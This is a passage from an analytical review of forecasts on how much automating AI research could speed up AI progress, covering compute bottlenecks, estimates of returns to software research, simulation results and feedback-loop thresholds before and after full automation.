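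The fixed ratio is a particular problem for near-frontier experiments, because it implies that their number never changed, while the regression is meant to estimate how companies traded them off against labour. It also puts training compute on both sides of the equation, so part of the close fit is automatic. The staff numbers are also flawed, because they include people who do no research, and many of the wage figures come from job advertisements and salary websites.

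In one of Whitfill and Wu's checks, calculating compute prices differently lowered the raw-compute σ from 2.58 to 0.89, which makes labour and compute slight complements, although they describe their results as qualitatively similar in every check. The corresponding ρ of −0.12 gives a ceiling of about 325x with a compute weight of one half and about 30x with a weight of two thirds. The estimate for near-frontier experiments is also imprecise. With the larger of its two standard errors, the 95% interval extends up to a σ of about 0.72, which gives a ceiling of 5.8x at a weight of one half, so even this pessimistic measure does not rule out a 3x speedup.

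### Ways round the bottleneck

Chan and colleagues, including Davidson, describe the evidence on compute bottlenecks as mixed and list several ways around them. AI researchers could learn more from small experiments, use better software to run each experiment with less compute, switch to approaches that need less of it, or find improvements that need no experiments.

Smaller experiments are the most promising of these. Whitfill and Wu's model includes a factor for how far researchers can extrapolate from small experiments to full-size ones. If an experiment at a thousandth of full size is as informative as a full-size one, the same chips can run 1,000 times as many useful experiments. A constant factor has no effect on their estimates, but AI might increase it. In the strictest case, where σ is zero, a 10x gain in research input would require experiments to shrink to a tenth of today's size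 and remain as informative. With λ at 0.6, they would have to shrink by a factor of 46 for a progress multiplier of 10, about 6 for a multiplier of 3, and 2 for a multiplier of 1.5.

Chan and colleagues argue that researchers can already extrapolate from very small models. They cite two papers on scaling laws, which predict a model's performance from its size and training data. These are a 2020 paper by Kaplan and colleagues and the 2022 Chinchilla paper by Hoffmann and colleagues. But *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) notes that Kaplan and colleagues misjudged the balance between model size and data, partly because the models they extrapolated from were too small. It estimates that correcting the mistake made training 3.7 times as efficient at the scale used in 2023.

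More efficient algorithms ease the compute limit less than one might expect. Suppose a new method halves the compute needed to train a model of a given ability. The company can then run twice as many experiments at that level, but it can also train a better flagship model with the chips it has. An experiment close to the new flagship's level takes as much compute as a near-frontier experiment did before, as Chan and colleagues concede in a note. The argument that efficiency eases the limit works only if experiments far below the frontier remain informative, so it depends on extrapolation too.

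Some improvements hardly need experiments. An engineer can often check that a faster program gives the same results as the old one without having to train a large model. But these gains can run out quickly. Cunningham and colleagues give the example that low-level chip code running at 50% of its possible efficiency can improve only by a factor of two.

Whitfill and Wu treat all labour as equal in quality, so their ceiling applies only to adding more researchers of similar ability. Better research taste could raise the speedup further because, as in the AI Futures Model, it increases the value of every experiment.

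Poor judgement may limit today's AI research agents more than a lack of compute does. In *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (2026), OpenAI's Codex agent repeated its research projects on newer, faster chips with a matched budget. Its average score from an automated reviewer fell from 4.51 to 4.26, and the paper concludes that poor experiment design was the limiting factor. But small projects by an agent that plans badly are weak evidence about a company with thousands of excellent AI researchers, where chips would be much scarcer relative to good ideas.

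*AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), an interview study, reports that compute came up as a possible limit in 11 interviews. Some researchers saw it as an engineering problem that companies could solve by scaling up, while others saw it as a physical barrier to explosive growth.

### Algorithms that need scale

Ho and colleagues estimated in 2024 that algorithms for pre-training became 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. To find out where this gain came from, Gundlach and colleagues removed improvements one at a time from a small Transformer, the type of neural network behind today's language models, and measured how much more compute it then needed. Relative to an LSTM, an older type of network, all the improvements they tested made training only 7.9 times as efficient. With published estimates for improvements they did not test, the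 total was still below 100.

Gundlach and colleagues trained LSTMs and Transformers at several sizes and found that the Transformer's advantage grows with scale, from 7.9x at a modest level of performance to 29x at a better one. They extrapolated this to about 77x at 2017 compute levels. At 2023 training budgets, switching from LSTMs to Transformers accounts for a 352x gain, and correcting Kaplan's rule accounts for 3.7x. Together, these two changes make up 88%, on a logarithmic scale, of the 3,360x gain that the researchers could reconstruct.

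A company that had never bought more chips would therefore have gained far less from the same discoveries. It might also have missed some of them, because an algorithm that is valuable at large scale can look unimpressive in a small test. This partly weakens the case for smaller experiments. Gundlach and colleagues did detect the Transformer's growing advantage using models of at most 29 million parameters, tiny by current standards. However, they already knew which architecture had won, and a researcher choosing among hundreds of new ideas would not know which ones would succeed.

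Another limitation is that the study extrapolates its 2023 figures a very long way from small models. Its experiments also leave out improvements in training data, as well as the reinforcement learning and agent software of recent years. Cunningham and colleagues accept that it is wrong to assume, as is usual, that an algorithm is equally useful at any scale. But they suggest that researchers may have developed algorithms for large scales because chips were becoming more plentiful. If so, researchers with fixed hardware might look for and find different algorithms.

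Scale dependence affects how much progress a speedup produces more than it affects the speedup itself. Even if AI found new algorithms ten times as fast as people would, a year of this with fixed hardware could bring much less than ten years of past progress, because some past progress came from using known algorithms at larger scales. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate the extreme case with a formula in which capability equals *T* times the smaller of *A* and *T*, where *A* is algorithmic quality and *T* is training compute. Once *A* exceeds *T*, better algorithms add nothing until the company gets more chips.

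*Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) attributes most progress at the frontier to compute. Over the period it covers, compute grew almost 5,000-fold, while algorithmic improvements shared across the industry made it 7.5 times as effective. On a logarithmic scale, software's share of progress would be about 19%, well below the half or two thirds that other forecasters assume. Making software progress 1.5, 3 or 10 times as fast would then speed up overall progress by only 1.1x, 1.4x or 2.7x. These figures leave out individual developers' private techniques, which can change the compute needed for a given ability by a factor of up to 61.

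The same paper reports that the compute needed to reach modest abilities fell by a factor of up to 8,000. This fits poorly with Gundlach and colleagues' finding of slow progress at small scales, although the 8,000-fold figure also includes innovations specific to individual developers and models.

### The case for experiments

Ho and Whitfill argue that statistics on past research can do little more to settle the question. Staff and compute grew together, so their effects are hard to separate. Companies also borrow ideas from universities and from other fields of AI, which makes it hard to tell how much research produced a given improvement.

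Accounting for compute can reverse the finding that software progress could accelerate on its own. One analysis estimated the returns to software research, *r*, which measures how many times software efficiency doubles for each doubling of cumulative research effort. A value above 1 would allow progress to accelerate on its own, and the central estimates for three fields of AI ranged from 1.2 to 1.9. These estimates treat labour as the only input that matters. If research input is instead a Cobb-Douglas function of labour and compute, with a weight of two thirds on compute, *r* falls to between 0.4 and 0.6.

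Ho and Whitfill therefore want researchers to run experiments. A company could give its teams randomly chosen compute budgets and compare how much they discover. It could also test whether algorithms that work in small training runs still work in large ones, or measure how much software progress comes from better data. They admit these experiments might not settle the matter, partly because a test at the frontier costs as much as a frontier training run, which few organisations can afford.

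The test would also be more informative with a larger increase in labour. If a company doubled the staff of some teams, the gain would be 1.28x under a ceiling of 1.5x and 1.39x under a ceiling of 10x, which would be hard to tell apart. With 100 times the labour, the gains would be 1.5x and 4.8x. Cunningham and colleagues suggest using AI labour instead of people because it is cheaper, and this could also make such large increases possible. Their cheapest proposal is to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both, but a doubling would again be too small to distinguish the ceilings easily.

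As of October 2026, researchers had not resolved how experiment compute limits the speedup. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, a paper published that month, models only AI replacing human thinking and leaves experiment compute to future work.

### Which speedups fixed hardware permits

The following ceilings assume unlimited AI labour, a compute weight of one half and no improvement in research taste or extrapolation.

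| Relation between labour and compute | Ceiling on research input | Ceiling on software progress, λ = 0.6 | Speedups permitted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Substitutes (Whitfill and Wu, raw compute) | None | None | 1.5x, 3x and 10x |
| Cobb-Douglas (Ho and Whitfill) | None | None | All three, with enough labour |
| Slight complements (Whitfill and Wu, raw compute with different prices) | 325x | 32x | 1.5x, 3x and 10x |
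| Complements (Whitfill and Wu, near-frontier experiments, top of 95% interval) | 5.8x | 2.9x | 1.5x; 3x only if λ is above about 0.62 |
| Perfect complements (Whitfill and Wu, near-frontier experiments, central estimate) | 1x | 1x | None |

Large speedups can require far more labour. With Ho and Whitfill's weight of two thirds on compute and λ at 0.6, software progress rises with labour to the power 0.2. Speedups of 1.5x, 3x and 10x then require 7.6, 243 and 100,000 times as much labour, and a thousandfold increase in labour gives about 4x. Under these assumptions, full automation would comfortably produce a 3x speedup, but would probably fall short of 10x unless AI researchers also had better research taste than people.

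If Davidson et al. are right about the ways around the compute bottleneck, a 10x speedup could be possible even if compute and research labour are perfect complements. The speedup would come from better experiments, so it would require an AI that designs and interprets them much better than people do.

A low ceiling also changes what smaller speedups mean. If ρ were −1.7, research input could not exceed 1.5x even if AI did all the work, so a company that reported 1.5x could be years from full automation or already there. In either case, progress would be unlikely to accelerate on its own. Whitfill and Wu show that when labour and compute are complements, explosive growth requires ideas to become easier to find as software improves, which they consider fairly implausible. A reliable measurement of 10x on fixed hardware would be much more informative, because it would mean either that labour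 can replace experiments fairly well or that AI had learned to get far more from each experiment.

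## Software progress after full automation

Once AI does all of a company's research, better software lets the same chips run more AI researchers, or more capable ones, who can then improve the software further. But each discovery leaves fewer easy ones to make. *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Eth and Davidson, 2025) examines which effect would be stronger if hardware stayed fixed. If the feedback is stronger, progress keeps getting faster, which is a software intelligence explosion. If the growing difficulty is stronger, the speedup from automation gradually fades.

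### When progress accelerates

Eth and Davidson start with a toy example. One AI researcher writes one paper a month, and two papers contain enough ideas to double the software's efficiency, so the same chips can run two researchers. Suppose the next doubling takes six papers and the one after it takes 18. Two researchers need three months to write six papers, and four researchers need four and a half months to write 18. Each doubling takes longer than the last, even though the workforce doubles each time.

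If the second doubling takes only three papers, two researchers finish it in a month and a half. If each later doubling also needs half again as many papers as the one before, it takes three quarters as long, and progress would become infinitely fast after eight months if physical limits on real software didn't prevent it. Progress speeds up only if the number of papers needed grows by less than a factor of two with each doubling, because the workforce also doubles.

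This dividing line corresponds to returns to software research (*r*) of 1, or one doubling of efficiency for each doubling of cumulative research effort. In the toy example, *r* is about 0.6 when the number of papers triples and 1.7 when it grows by half. Forethought's *Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate?* gives human population growth as an example of *r* above 1. More people could grow more food, and they also came up with better ways to farm. The population took 1,100 years to double from its level in year 0 and 40 years to double from its level in 1960.

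Progress can be fast for a while even if *r* is below 1. If we ignore any penalty for parallel work, each doubling takes 2^(1/*r* − 1) times as long as the last. If the first takes a month and *r* is 0.7, the next four take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days. Software would improve about 30-fold in ten months, which Eth and Davidson compare to a year of recent growth in AI capacity from software, hardware and spending combined. If *r* were 3 instead, the next four doublings would take 19, 12, 8 and 5 days.

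### Estimates of the returns

Researchers can estimate *r* before AI automates anything by comparing growth in human research effort with improvement in software. Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* does this for five fields.

| Field | Central estimate of *r* | Measure of research effort |
|---|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.8 | Tests of proposed changes to the Stockfish chess program |
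| Linear programming (optimisation under constraints) | 1.1 | Number of people publishing on the subject |
| Computer vision | 1.4 | Number of people publishing on the subject |
| Reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error) | 1.6 | Number of people publishing on the subject |
| Boolean satisfiability (solving logical formulas) | 3.5 | Number of people publishing on the subject |

Epoch AI gives the most weight to chess, where the data are best. Stockfish's developers estimate the playing strength gained from each new version, and Epoch AI converted these gains into equivalent computing time. The more exact estimate of *r* is 0.83 with a standard error of 0.15, so 1 is just over one standard error away. For each of the other four fields, Epoch AI had a single data point, the average rate of improvement over several years. The central estimates for these fields are all above 1, but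 none significantly. For computer vision, the 90% interval runs from 0.8 to 2.4.

Data from some of these fields also measure the wrong kind of efficiency. The feedback loop depends on how much compute a company needs to run AI researchers. The vision data measure the compute needed to train a model, and the reinforcement learning data measure how many examples a system needs to learn from.

Eth and Davidson raise such estimates for two reasons. Improvements made after pre-training multiply the gains from better pre-training, and more capable AI is worth more than additional copies of the old AI. Each adjustment could double *r* at most, bringing their best guess to between 1 and 4. They then lower it to between 0.5 and 2 because past researchers had a growing supply of chips for experiments. This range includes both acceleration and a fading speedup.

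In its later simulation, Forethought starts from the computer vision estimate and makes the adjustments one at a time.

| Step | Estimate of *r* after this step |
|---|---|
| Epoch AI's estimate for computer vision | 1.4 |
| Count the greater ability of models trained with better algorithms | 2.8 |
| Add improvements made after pre-training | 4 |
| Remove the growth in experiment compute | 3 |
| Remove discoveries that became possible only on larger hardware | 1.7 |
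| Allow for easy discoveries that researchers will have made by 2030 | 1.2 |

Forethought puts a range of 0.4 to 3.6 around the final figure, which gives a probability of about 60% that *r* is above 1. But modest changes to the steps would lower the central estimate to about 1 or below. The first adjustment doubles *r* as a compromise between small machine-learning experiments, which suggest a factor of 1.7, and studies of human productivity, which suggest 2.5. Using a factor of 1.7 would make the final estimate 1.02. Applying the same steps to Epoch AI's chess estimate instead of its vision estimate gives about 0.7.

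The adjustment for experiment compute may also be too small. Forethought assumes elsewhere that labour and experiment compute contribute equally to software progress. If the number of useful experiments had grown as fast as the number of researchers, half of the past progress would be due to compute, and the adjustment should lower *r* from 4 to 2 instead of 3. The final estimate would then be about 0.8. Forethought makes a smaller reduction because the most useful experiments are close to the size of the largest training runs, and companies cannot run many more of those than before.

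The value of *r* also depends on what counts as a doubling of software. Running twice as many copies on the same chips clearly does, but it is harder to say how much smarter each copy must be to count as one. Chan and colleagues, who use an equivalent condition for acceleration, consider it unclear how to weigh the two kinds of improvement against each other. If only the number of copies counts, Forethought estimates *r* at 1 to 2 and considers a value above 1 fairly likely. But that estimate leaves out the last three steps in the table, which lower the main estimate by 70%. Applying the same reduction would give an *r* of 0.3 to 0.6.

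These estimates all apply to the period after full automation. The feedback is weaker while people still do some of the research, and a rough calculation by Cunningham and colleagues puts today's feedback below the level needed for acceleration.

### The speedup on the first day

The value of *r* determines whether progress speeds up or slows down after full automation, but not how fast it is at the start. Eth and Davidson estimate that software efficiency now doubles about every six months, and guess that full automation might cut the doubling time to a month or two. That would be a speedup of 3x to 6x.

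Forethought estimates the initial speedup in more detail for the scenario in the survey of five AI company employees, in which each researcher is replaced by 30 AI systems that are equally capable and think 30 times as fast. Forethought considers these systems less capable than AI 2027's superhuman AI researcher and probably closer to its superhuman coder.

One estimate, from a simple formula, is 15x. Forethought gives labour and experiment compute equal weight, so making every researcher 30 times as fast speeds up software progress by 30^0.5, or 5.5x. Having 30 times as many researchers multiplies that by only 30^0.3, or 2.8x, because of the penalty for parallel work. The employees' answers suggest 10x or 28x, depending on how the question was asked, and AI 2027's poll about working with less compute suggests 21x.

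*Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation* compares a normal AI company, with 4,000 researchers and a year to work, to one with 800 less capable researchers and only a week. Its guess is that the normal company would progress at least ten times as fast. Forethought's formula roughly agrees, giving about 11x for the differences in time and staff alone. If losing most of its researchers would slow a company down this much, gaining many more might speed it up a lot, but the gain could be much smaller than the loss. The slow company has more chips than its staff can use, while a company with abundant AI labour would be short of chips.

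Forethought estimates that full automation would speed up software progress by 2x to 32x, with a median of 8x. This is lower than most of the estimates, partly because earlier AI systems will already have found many of the easiest improvements. Under this distribution, there is a 15% chance that full automation gives less than 3x and a 42% chance that it gives more than 10x. A speedup of 1.5x is below the range, so a company at that level has probably not automated all its research, unless a shortage of chips is holding it back more than Forethought expects.

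Forethought's baseline is the pace of progress from 2020 to 2024, so these speedups equal progress multipliers only if researchers without AI help would still make progress at that pace.

### How the speed changes

In Forethought's model, the growth rate of software efficiency *S* is

growth rate of *S* = *k* × *L*^*p* × *S*^(−*p*/*r*),

where *L* is research labour, *k* is a constant and *p* is how strongly progress responds to more parallel labour. The last factor represents ideas becoming harder to find. After full automation, labour grows in proportion to software efficiency. Replacing *L* with *S* gives

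growth rate of *S* ∝ *S*^(*p*(1 − 1/*r*)).

Progress accelerates only if *r* is above 1, which makes the exponent positive. Forethought's median for *p*, the exponent that also converts labour uplift into software progress, is 0.3.

The table applies the formula to a 100-fold gain in software efficiency, with *r* constant. The rows with *p* at 0.5 show what happens if additional labour is more useful than Forethought's median implies.

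| *p* | *r* | 1.5x becomes | 3x becomes | 10x becomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.8x | 1.7x | 5.5x |
| 0.3 | 1.2 | 1.9x | 3.8x | 12.6x |
| 0.3 | 2 | 3x | 6x | 20x |
| 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.6x | 1.1x | 3.7x |
| 0.5 | 1.2 | 2.2x | 4.4x | 15x |
| 0.5 | 2 | 4.7x | 9.5x | 32x |

With Forethought's median *r* of 1.2 and *p* at 0.3, each doubling of software takes only about 3% less time than the one before, and a speedup that starts at 3x is still below 4x after a 100-fold gain in software. Forethought measures software by how many additional copies an improvement is worth, and assumes it has recently doubled every three months. At that pace, a 100-fold gain takes about 20 months. With *p* still at 0.3, it would take five to nine months starting from a 3x speedup and six to twelve weeks starting from 10x, depending on *r*.

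The progress multiplier rises even when progress slows down, so a rising multiplier is not enough to show that progress is accelerating. Suppose a company starts at 10x, *r* is 0.7 and *p* is 0.3. After a 100-fold gain, software progress has slowed from 10 times to 5.5 times the pace unaided human researchers would have managed at the start. But ideas are now so much harder to find that those researchers would make progress at about a seventh of that pace, so the multiplier has risen to 40.

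The same equation lets us compare *r* across models, because each doubling of the multiplier takes 2^(1/*r* − 1) times as long as the previous one, whatever the value of *p*. In AI 2027's takeoff forecast, this ratio is about 0.7, so *r* is about 2. The AI Futures Model's median case from December 2025 implies an *r* of about 0.8, and the settings its forecasters used in August 2026 imply 0.9 for Lifland, 1.1 for Halstead and 1.2 for Kokotajlo. These AI Futures Model figures count only gains in research taste, so they are loosely comparable with Forethought's *r*. Forethought places AI 2027 towards the aggressive end of its own forecasts, and gives about a 20% chance that events move faster than in AI 2027's median scenario.

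### How far software can improve

Even if *r* is above 1, progress can't accelerate forever, because there is a limit to what software can achieve on given hardware. Forethought assumes that *r* falls by the same amount with each doubling of software and reaches zero at that limit. If *r* starts at 1.2, it drops below 1 after a sixth of the doublings needed to reach the limit, and progress slows from then on.

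Forethought estimates the distance to the limit in two parts. It first compares AI training with human learning, assuming that training the first AI to automate all AI research will take 10^28 arithmetic operations and that a person's lifetime of learning takes about 10^24. Training would have to become 10,000 times as efficient to match human learning, with an uncertainty range of 100 to a million times. Forethought then lists ways training could become more efficient than human learning.

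| Source of improvement over human learning | Estimated gain |
|---|---|
| More data, since people learn from little for the size of their brains | 10x to 100,000x |
| A larger share of relevant data | 3x to 10x |
| Better data | 3x to 300x |
| Freedom from the physical constraints of the brain | 3x to 100x |
| Combining the best of human variation | 3x to 10x |
| Better learning algorithms | 3x to 30x |
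| Better coordination between AI systems | 3x to 10x |

The low ends multiply to about 10^4 and the high ends to about 10^14. Forethought lowers the high end to 10^10 because 10^14 seems extreme and some gains may overlap. Including the distance to human learning gives a total of 10^6 to 10^16. At the recent growth rate of effective compute, this equals 6 to 16 years of AI progress.

These ranges are mostly guesses. Readers of the forecast have asked why better learning algorithms should be worth 3x to 30x and not 300x or 3,000,000x. Davidson, who helped build the simulation, replied that he had interviewed experts and asked them to estimate the gains. He agreed that the numbers were particularly untrustworthy, but thought they still contained some information. For example, the interviews turned up several large improvements over the brain, when they might have turned up none.

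The critics also worried that the equations and thousands of simulated outcomes make the forecast look better supported than it is. Davidson answered that the model is only four lines of code, and that stating the assumptions as numbers lets other people change them. When he raised the high end of his range for gains beyond human learning from 10^10 to 10^16, the chance of fitting ten years of progress into one rose by about ten percentage points, while the chance of fitting in three years hardly changed. Guesses about the distance to the limit therefore matter mainly for the forecast's most extreme outcomes.

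### Progress over a year

Forethought combined its ranges for the initial speedup, *r*, *p* and the distance to the limit in many simulations. Hardware stayed fixed throughout.

| Total AI progress | Within one year | Within four months |
|---|---|---|
| At least 3 years' worth | about 60% | about 40% |
| At least 10 years' worth | about 20% | about 10% |

Three years of progress is roughly the gap between GPT-2 and the first version of ChatGPT, or between that version and OpenAI's o3. With hardware fixed, matching that progress takes six years' worth of software progress. The results are for the fastest year in each simulation, which is not necessarily the first.

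The speedup on the first day can differ greatly from the average over the first year. The next table shows hand calculations from Forethought's equations. They assume that *p* is 0.3 and that software's limit is 11 years of progress away, the middle of the range.

| *r* at the start | Average over the first year from 1.5x | From 3x | From 10x |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 1.2x | 2.1x | about 4x |
| 1.2 | 1.7x | 3.5x | about 9x |
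| 2 | 2.3x | more than 10x | more than 15x |

With *r* at 0.7, a company that starts at 10x averages about 4x over the year, which amounts to two years of total AI progress. With *r* at 2, a company that starts at only 3x makes more progress in a year than one that starts at 10x with *r* at 1.2. The speedup on the day of full automation therefore isn't enough to forecast how much AI will improve in the following year. A measurement a few months later, after software had improved a great deal, would show whether progress was slowing.

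Forethought tried two changes to the model. In the first, new AI systems have to train from scratch, so as progress accelerates, the company uses some of its efficiency gains to shorten training. This hardly affects the results, because it also makes progress slow down more gradually when *r* is below 1.

In the second version, AI speeds up research gradually over the five years before full automation. At the median, the speedup passes 1.5x more than four years before full automation and 3x about three and a half years before. These dates are assumptions, so they can't be used to predict how soon a company at 3x would automate all its research. The chance of ten years of progress in one year rises from just under 20% to about 30%, despite the gradual start, because Forethought also raised the median *r* from 1.2 to 1.7 and the distance to the limit by a factor of 1,000. It had lowered both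 in the main version to allow for progress before full automation, which the second version simulates directly.

### A large speedup without acceleration

Ryan Greenblatt argued in 2026 that full automation would probably speed up AI progress greatly even if *r* were below 1. With *r* at 0.7, he estimated 3.5 years of progress in the first year. The company would suddenly have far more research labour, and the burst of progress would take time to fade.

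Forethought's equations support the argument, but at this *r*, Forethought's median initial speedup of 8x gives a little under two years of progress. Even an initial speedup of 30x gives only about three years. Greenblatt also points out that such a calculation overstates the change if it treats automation as sudden. By the time AI does all the research, slightly weaker systems will already have made many of the easier discoveries. To correct for this, he measured the initial speedup against AI systems from eight months earlier, which lowered his estimate to about 2.5 years.

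In one run of the AI Futures Model, AI progress falls just short of self-sustaining acceleration. In the year after full automation, AI makes slightly more than two normal years of progress, while the progress multiplier rises from 24 to 270.

One objection is that AI researchers that had only just reached human level would have no better research taste than people. They would need to find good ideas with far fewer experiments per success, and people seem to develop taste mainly by running experiments. Faster coding might still help by making each experiment cheaper to run. Another objection is that today's AI systems learn deep new skills only when a company trains the next version. If that remains true, AI could do all the research and think very fast, yet produce new ideas no faster than people. Greenblatt replied that this sounded like an AI that had automated perhaps 98% of the research,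 not all of it. The disagreement is partly about what counts as full automation, but it also shows that AI could take over nearly every task without a large speedup.

Davidson, in *Speed-up calculator*, responds to Greenblatt with a calculation that lets compute keep growing after full automation. More chips then add AI researchers faster than companies used to hire people. Better software adds still more. If *r* is below 1, one improvement leads to a smaller one, which leads to a smaller one again, and the total is

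1 + *r* + *r*² + … = 1/(1 − *r*).

The feedback alone makes progress 1.5 times as fast if *r* is one third, 3 times as fast if *r* is two thirds, and 10 times as fast if *r* is 0.9. With his best guesses for all the inputs, Davidson gets a 3.3x speedup for software and 2.1x for AI progress overall.

In this calculation, a speedup of about 3x can continue as long as compute grows at a constant rate, without any self-sustaining acceleration, but it would fade if hardware were fixed. Davidson's figure describes steady progress after full automation, while Greenblatt's describes the burst in the first year, so both can be right. Both also depend on the supply of chips. If growth in that supply has slowed by the time AI automates research, software will progress more slowly with or without AI, and the same multiple will represent less progress.

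## When feedback becomes self-sustaining before full automation

The returns to software research, *r*, determine whether progress accelerates once AI does all the research. Companies already use AI to improve AI while people still do much of the work, and this partial feedback could become self-sustaining before full automation. In September 2026, Cunningham and colleagues worked out how strong the feedback would have to be to sustain itself and made a first attempt to measure it. Their condition depends on how much each further improvement in AI adds to research productivity, rather than on the total gain so far.

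### The core feedback loop

An elasticity is the percentage by which an output changes when one input rises by 1% and the other inputs stay the same. If 1% more research effort yields 0.6% more discoveries, the elasticity is 0.6. When one step feeds into the next, their elasticities multiply.

In the core loop, more efficient software makes AI more capable, more capable AI makes research more productive, and more productive research makes software more efficient. With human labour and chips held fixed, progress keeps accelerating if

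return to research × response of research productivity to capability × response of capability to software efficiency > 1.

The return to research is the growth rate of software efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort, measured while software efficiency grows at a steady rate. It plays the same role as *r*, but research effort here includes chips as well as people. Cunningham and colleagues set it at 1 because software efficiency has roughly tripled each year, as have the staff and chips of leading companies.

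They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), Epoch AI's combined benchmark score. Across past models, each doubling of training compute went with a rise of about 4.5 points, or an elasticity of about 6.5 in their units. They assume that doubling software efficiency has the same effect. For the product to reach 1, each ECI point must then raise research productivity by about 1/6.5, or 15%.

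With a return of 1, each doubling of software efficiency takes twice as much research effort as the one before. To happen as quickly, the next doubling needs research to be twice as productive. The previous doubling added about 4.5 points. If each point raises research productivity by 15%, the total gain is nearly 2x. At 9% a point, the gain is only about 1.5x, so the next doubling takes longer.

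### Where the 9% comes from

Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025 together with Claude Code, its coding agent. Studies from around that time had not established that AI made engineers faster. Claude Opus 4.8 later scored 16 ECI points higher, and by then Anthropic's staff had reported a 4x productivity gain in a survey. If we assume no speedup at Claude 3.7 Sonnet, that is a gain of about 9% per ECI point, compounded.

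Cunningham and colleagues think the 4x figure is very likely an overestimate, so they treat 9% as generous, though still below 15%. The survey appeared in the documentation for another model, Claude Mythos Preview, so the 4x and 16-point figures may cover slightly different periods.

The estimate is also generous because the survey was about people's productivity, while research also needs compute for experiments. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that salaries made up about a third of the cost of developing models. If labour has a weight of one third, a 4x gain in staff productivity makes research only about 1.6 times as productive, or 3% per point.

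But the 15% threshold could be too high, because the tripling of software efficiency covers only pre-training. Cunningham and colleagues list one estimate of tenfold a year for all of AI development. That would raise the return to research to about 2.1 and lower the threshold to about 7%, below the 9%. The hand calculations below give the strength of the loop (the product of the three terms) under each pair of assumptions.

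| Gain in research productivity over 16 ECI points | Software efficiency grows 3x a year | Software efficiency grows 10x a year |
|---|---|---|
| 4x (staff gain counted in full) | 0.56 | 1.2 |
| 1.6x (staff gain with a weight of one third) | 0.19 | 0.39 |

Even if the average is correct, the loop could have recently crossed the threshold. Gains of 3% per point over the first eight points and 15% per point over the last eight would also multiply to about 4x. Cunningham and colleagues think the effect of each point is rising, because the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers much more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2.

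They also suggest estimating the middle term from spending. If companies spend their research budgets efficiently, this term equals the share spent on running AI researchers, multiplied by a factor for how much a more capable model is worth relative to more copies. Companies do not publish this share, but older studies imply a factor of 0.15 to 0.3. At 0.3, the loop would sustain itself once AI researchers accounted for about half of all research spending. At 0.15, it would fall just short even if they accounted for all of it.

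In a note for METR, Whitfill and Cunningham, two of the paper's co-authors, call the calibration a very loose first draft and say they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

### What the condition means for 1.5x, 3x and 10x

The condition depends on how much the next ECI point adds to research productivity, not on the total speedup so far. A company whose research is 1.5 times as productive meets it if the next point adds 20% to that productivity, while a company at 10x fails it if the next point adds only 5%.

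The gain per ECI point determines how quickly a company moves from one multiple to the next. Naam's *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* cites Epoch AI's rule of thumb that five ECI points correspond to about one doubling of METR's time horizon. If the horizon doubles every 4 to 4.5 months, as Kokotajlo and Lifland estimated in April 2026, the frontier gains about 14 points a year. The table uses that pace.

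| Change | At 15% a point | At 9% a point |
|---|---|---|
| Research productivity from 1.5x to 3x | 5 points, 4 months | 8 points, 7 months |
| Research productivity from 3x to 10x | 9 points, 7 months | 14 points, 12 months |
| Progress multiplier from 1.5x to 3x | 8 points, 7 months | 13 points, 11 months |
| Progress multiplier from 3x to 10x | 14 points, 12 months | 23 points, 20 months |

Research productivity is how much effective research effort a company gets from the same people and chips. The progress multiplier rises more slowly than productivity because of the penalty on parallel work. The last two rows include this penalty, using Forethought's exponent of 0.6.

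The times in the table depend on continued growth in chips. In the calibration, tripling software efficiency each year adds only about 7 ECI points a year, so with fixed hardware and no further speedup in research, the times would each be about twice as long.

The model also implies that if chips and staff keep growing at their usual rates and the loop has a constant strength ℓ below 1, capabilities eventually grow 1/(1 − ℓ) times as fast as they would without feedback. This follows from the same sum that Davidson used for the period after full automation. A company could therefore settle at an overall speedup of 1.5x, 3x or 10x without ever reaching a self-sustaining acceleration.

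### Growth spurts and narrow acceleration

A loop that crosses the threshold may not stay above it. AI is likely to be better at improving some parts of model development than others, and Cunningham and colleagues expect this to cause temporary growth spurts. Suppose training consists of two processes that use equal amounts of compute, and AI can improve only one of them. Making that process ten times as efficient makes training 1.8 times as efficient, and the total gain can't exceed 2x however much the process improves. A 1% improvement in the process makes training 0.5% more efficient at first, but only 0.09% more efficient after the tenfold gain.

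An experiment by Cunningham and others at METR suggests that such gains can run out quickly. They had an AI agent speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model that programmers compete to train as fast as possible. Each 1% gain in speed from human contributors cost about $2,500. The agent's first improvements were cheap, but its progress nearly stopped once it had spent a few thousand dollars. This was a single run on a task that many people had already worked on, so the agent might have gained more on a less explored problem.

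AI can also improve quickly at AI research without improving as much at other work. The core loop needs only the abilities that help researchers find better algorithms. These abilities may improve fastest on tasks where a computer can check the answer, such as making a program run faster. Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* argues that developers can generate and check their own training data in mathematics and coding, but have no equally good supply for many other tasks.

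Past progress has been similarly uneven. When reasoning models arrived, progress sped up on three of the four measures in Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated*. It did not speed up on the fourth, which is based on a test that gives models only five attempts and no outside tools. Epoch AI suggests that training had not focused on such settings.

Cunningham and colleagues add another term to their condition for broad abilities to accelerate. The term measures whether better algorithms are becoming more or less useful outside AI research. If it is negative enough, algorithms accelerate while broad abilities do not. A company could then have a genuine progress multiplier of 10 while its models improved much more slowly at law or management. Cunningham and colleagues think narrow acceleration is more likely than broad acceleration in the near term, although a narrow system might discover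 a learning method that made AI better at everything.

### Feedback through revenue and chips

The core loop holds hardware fixed, but better AI also earns money that companies can spend on chips and data. More chips allow larger training runs, more experiments and more AI researchers. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (2026), a working paper by Davidson, Basil Halperin and two co-authors, gives a general rule for networks of feedback loops like these. Cunningham and colleagues build on that paper.

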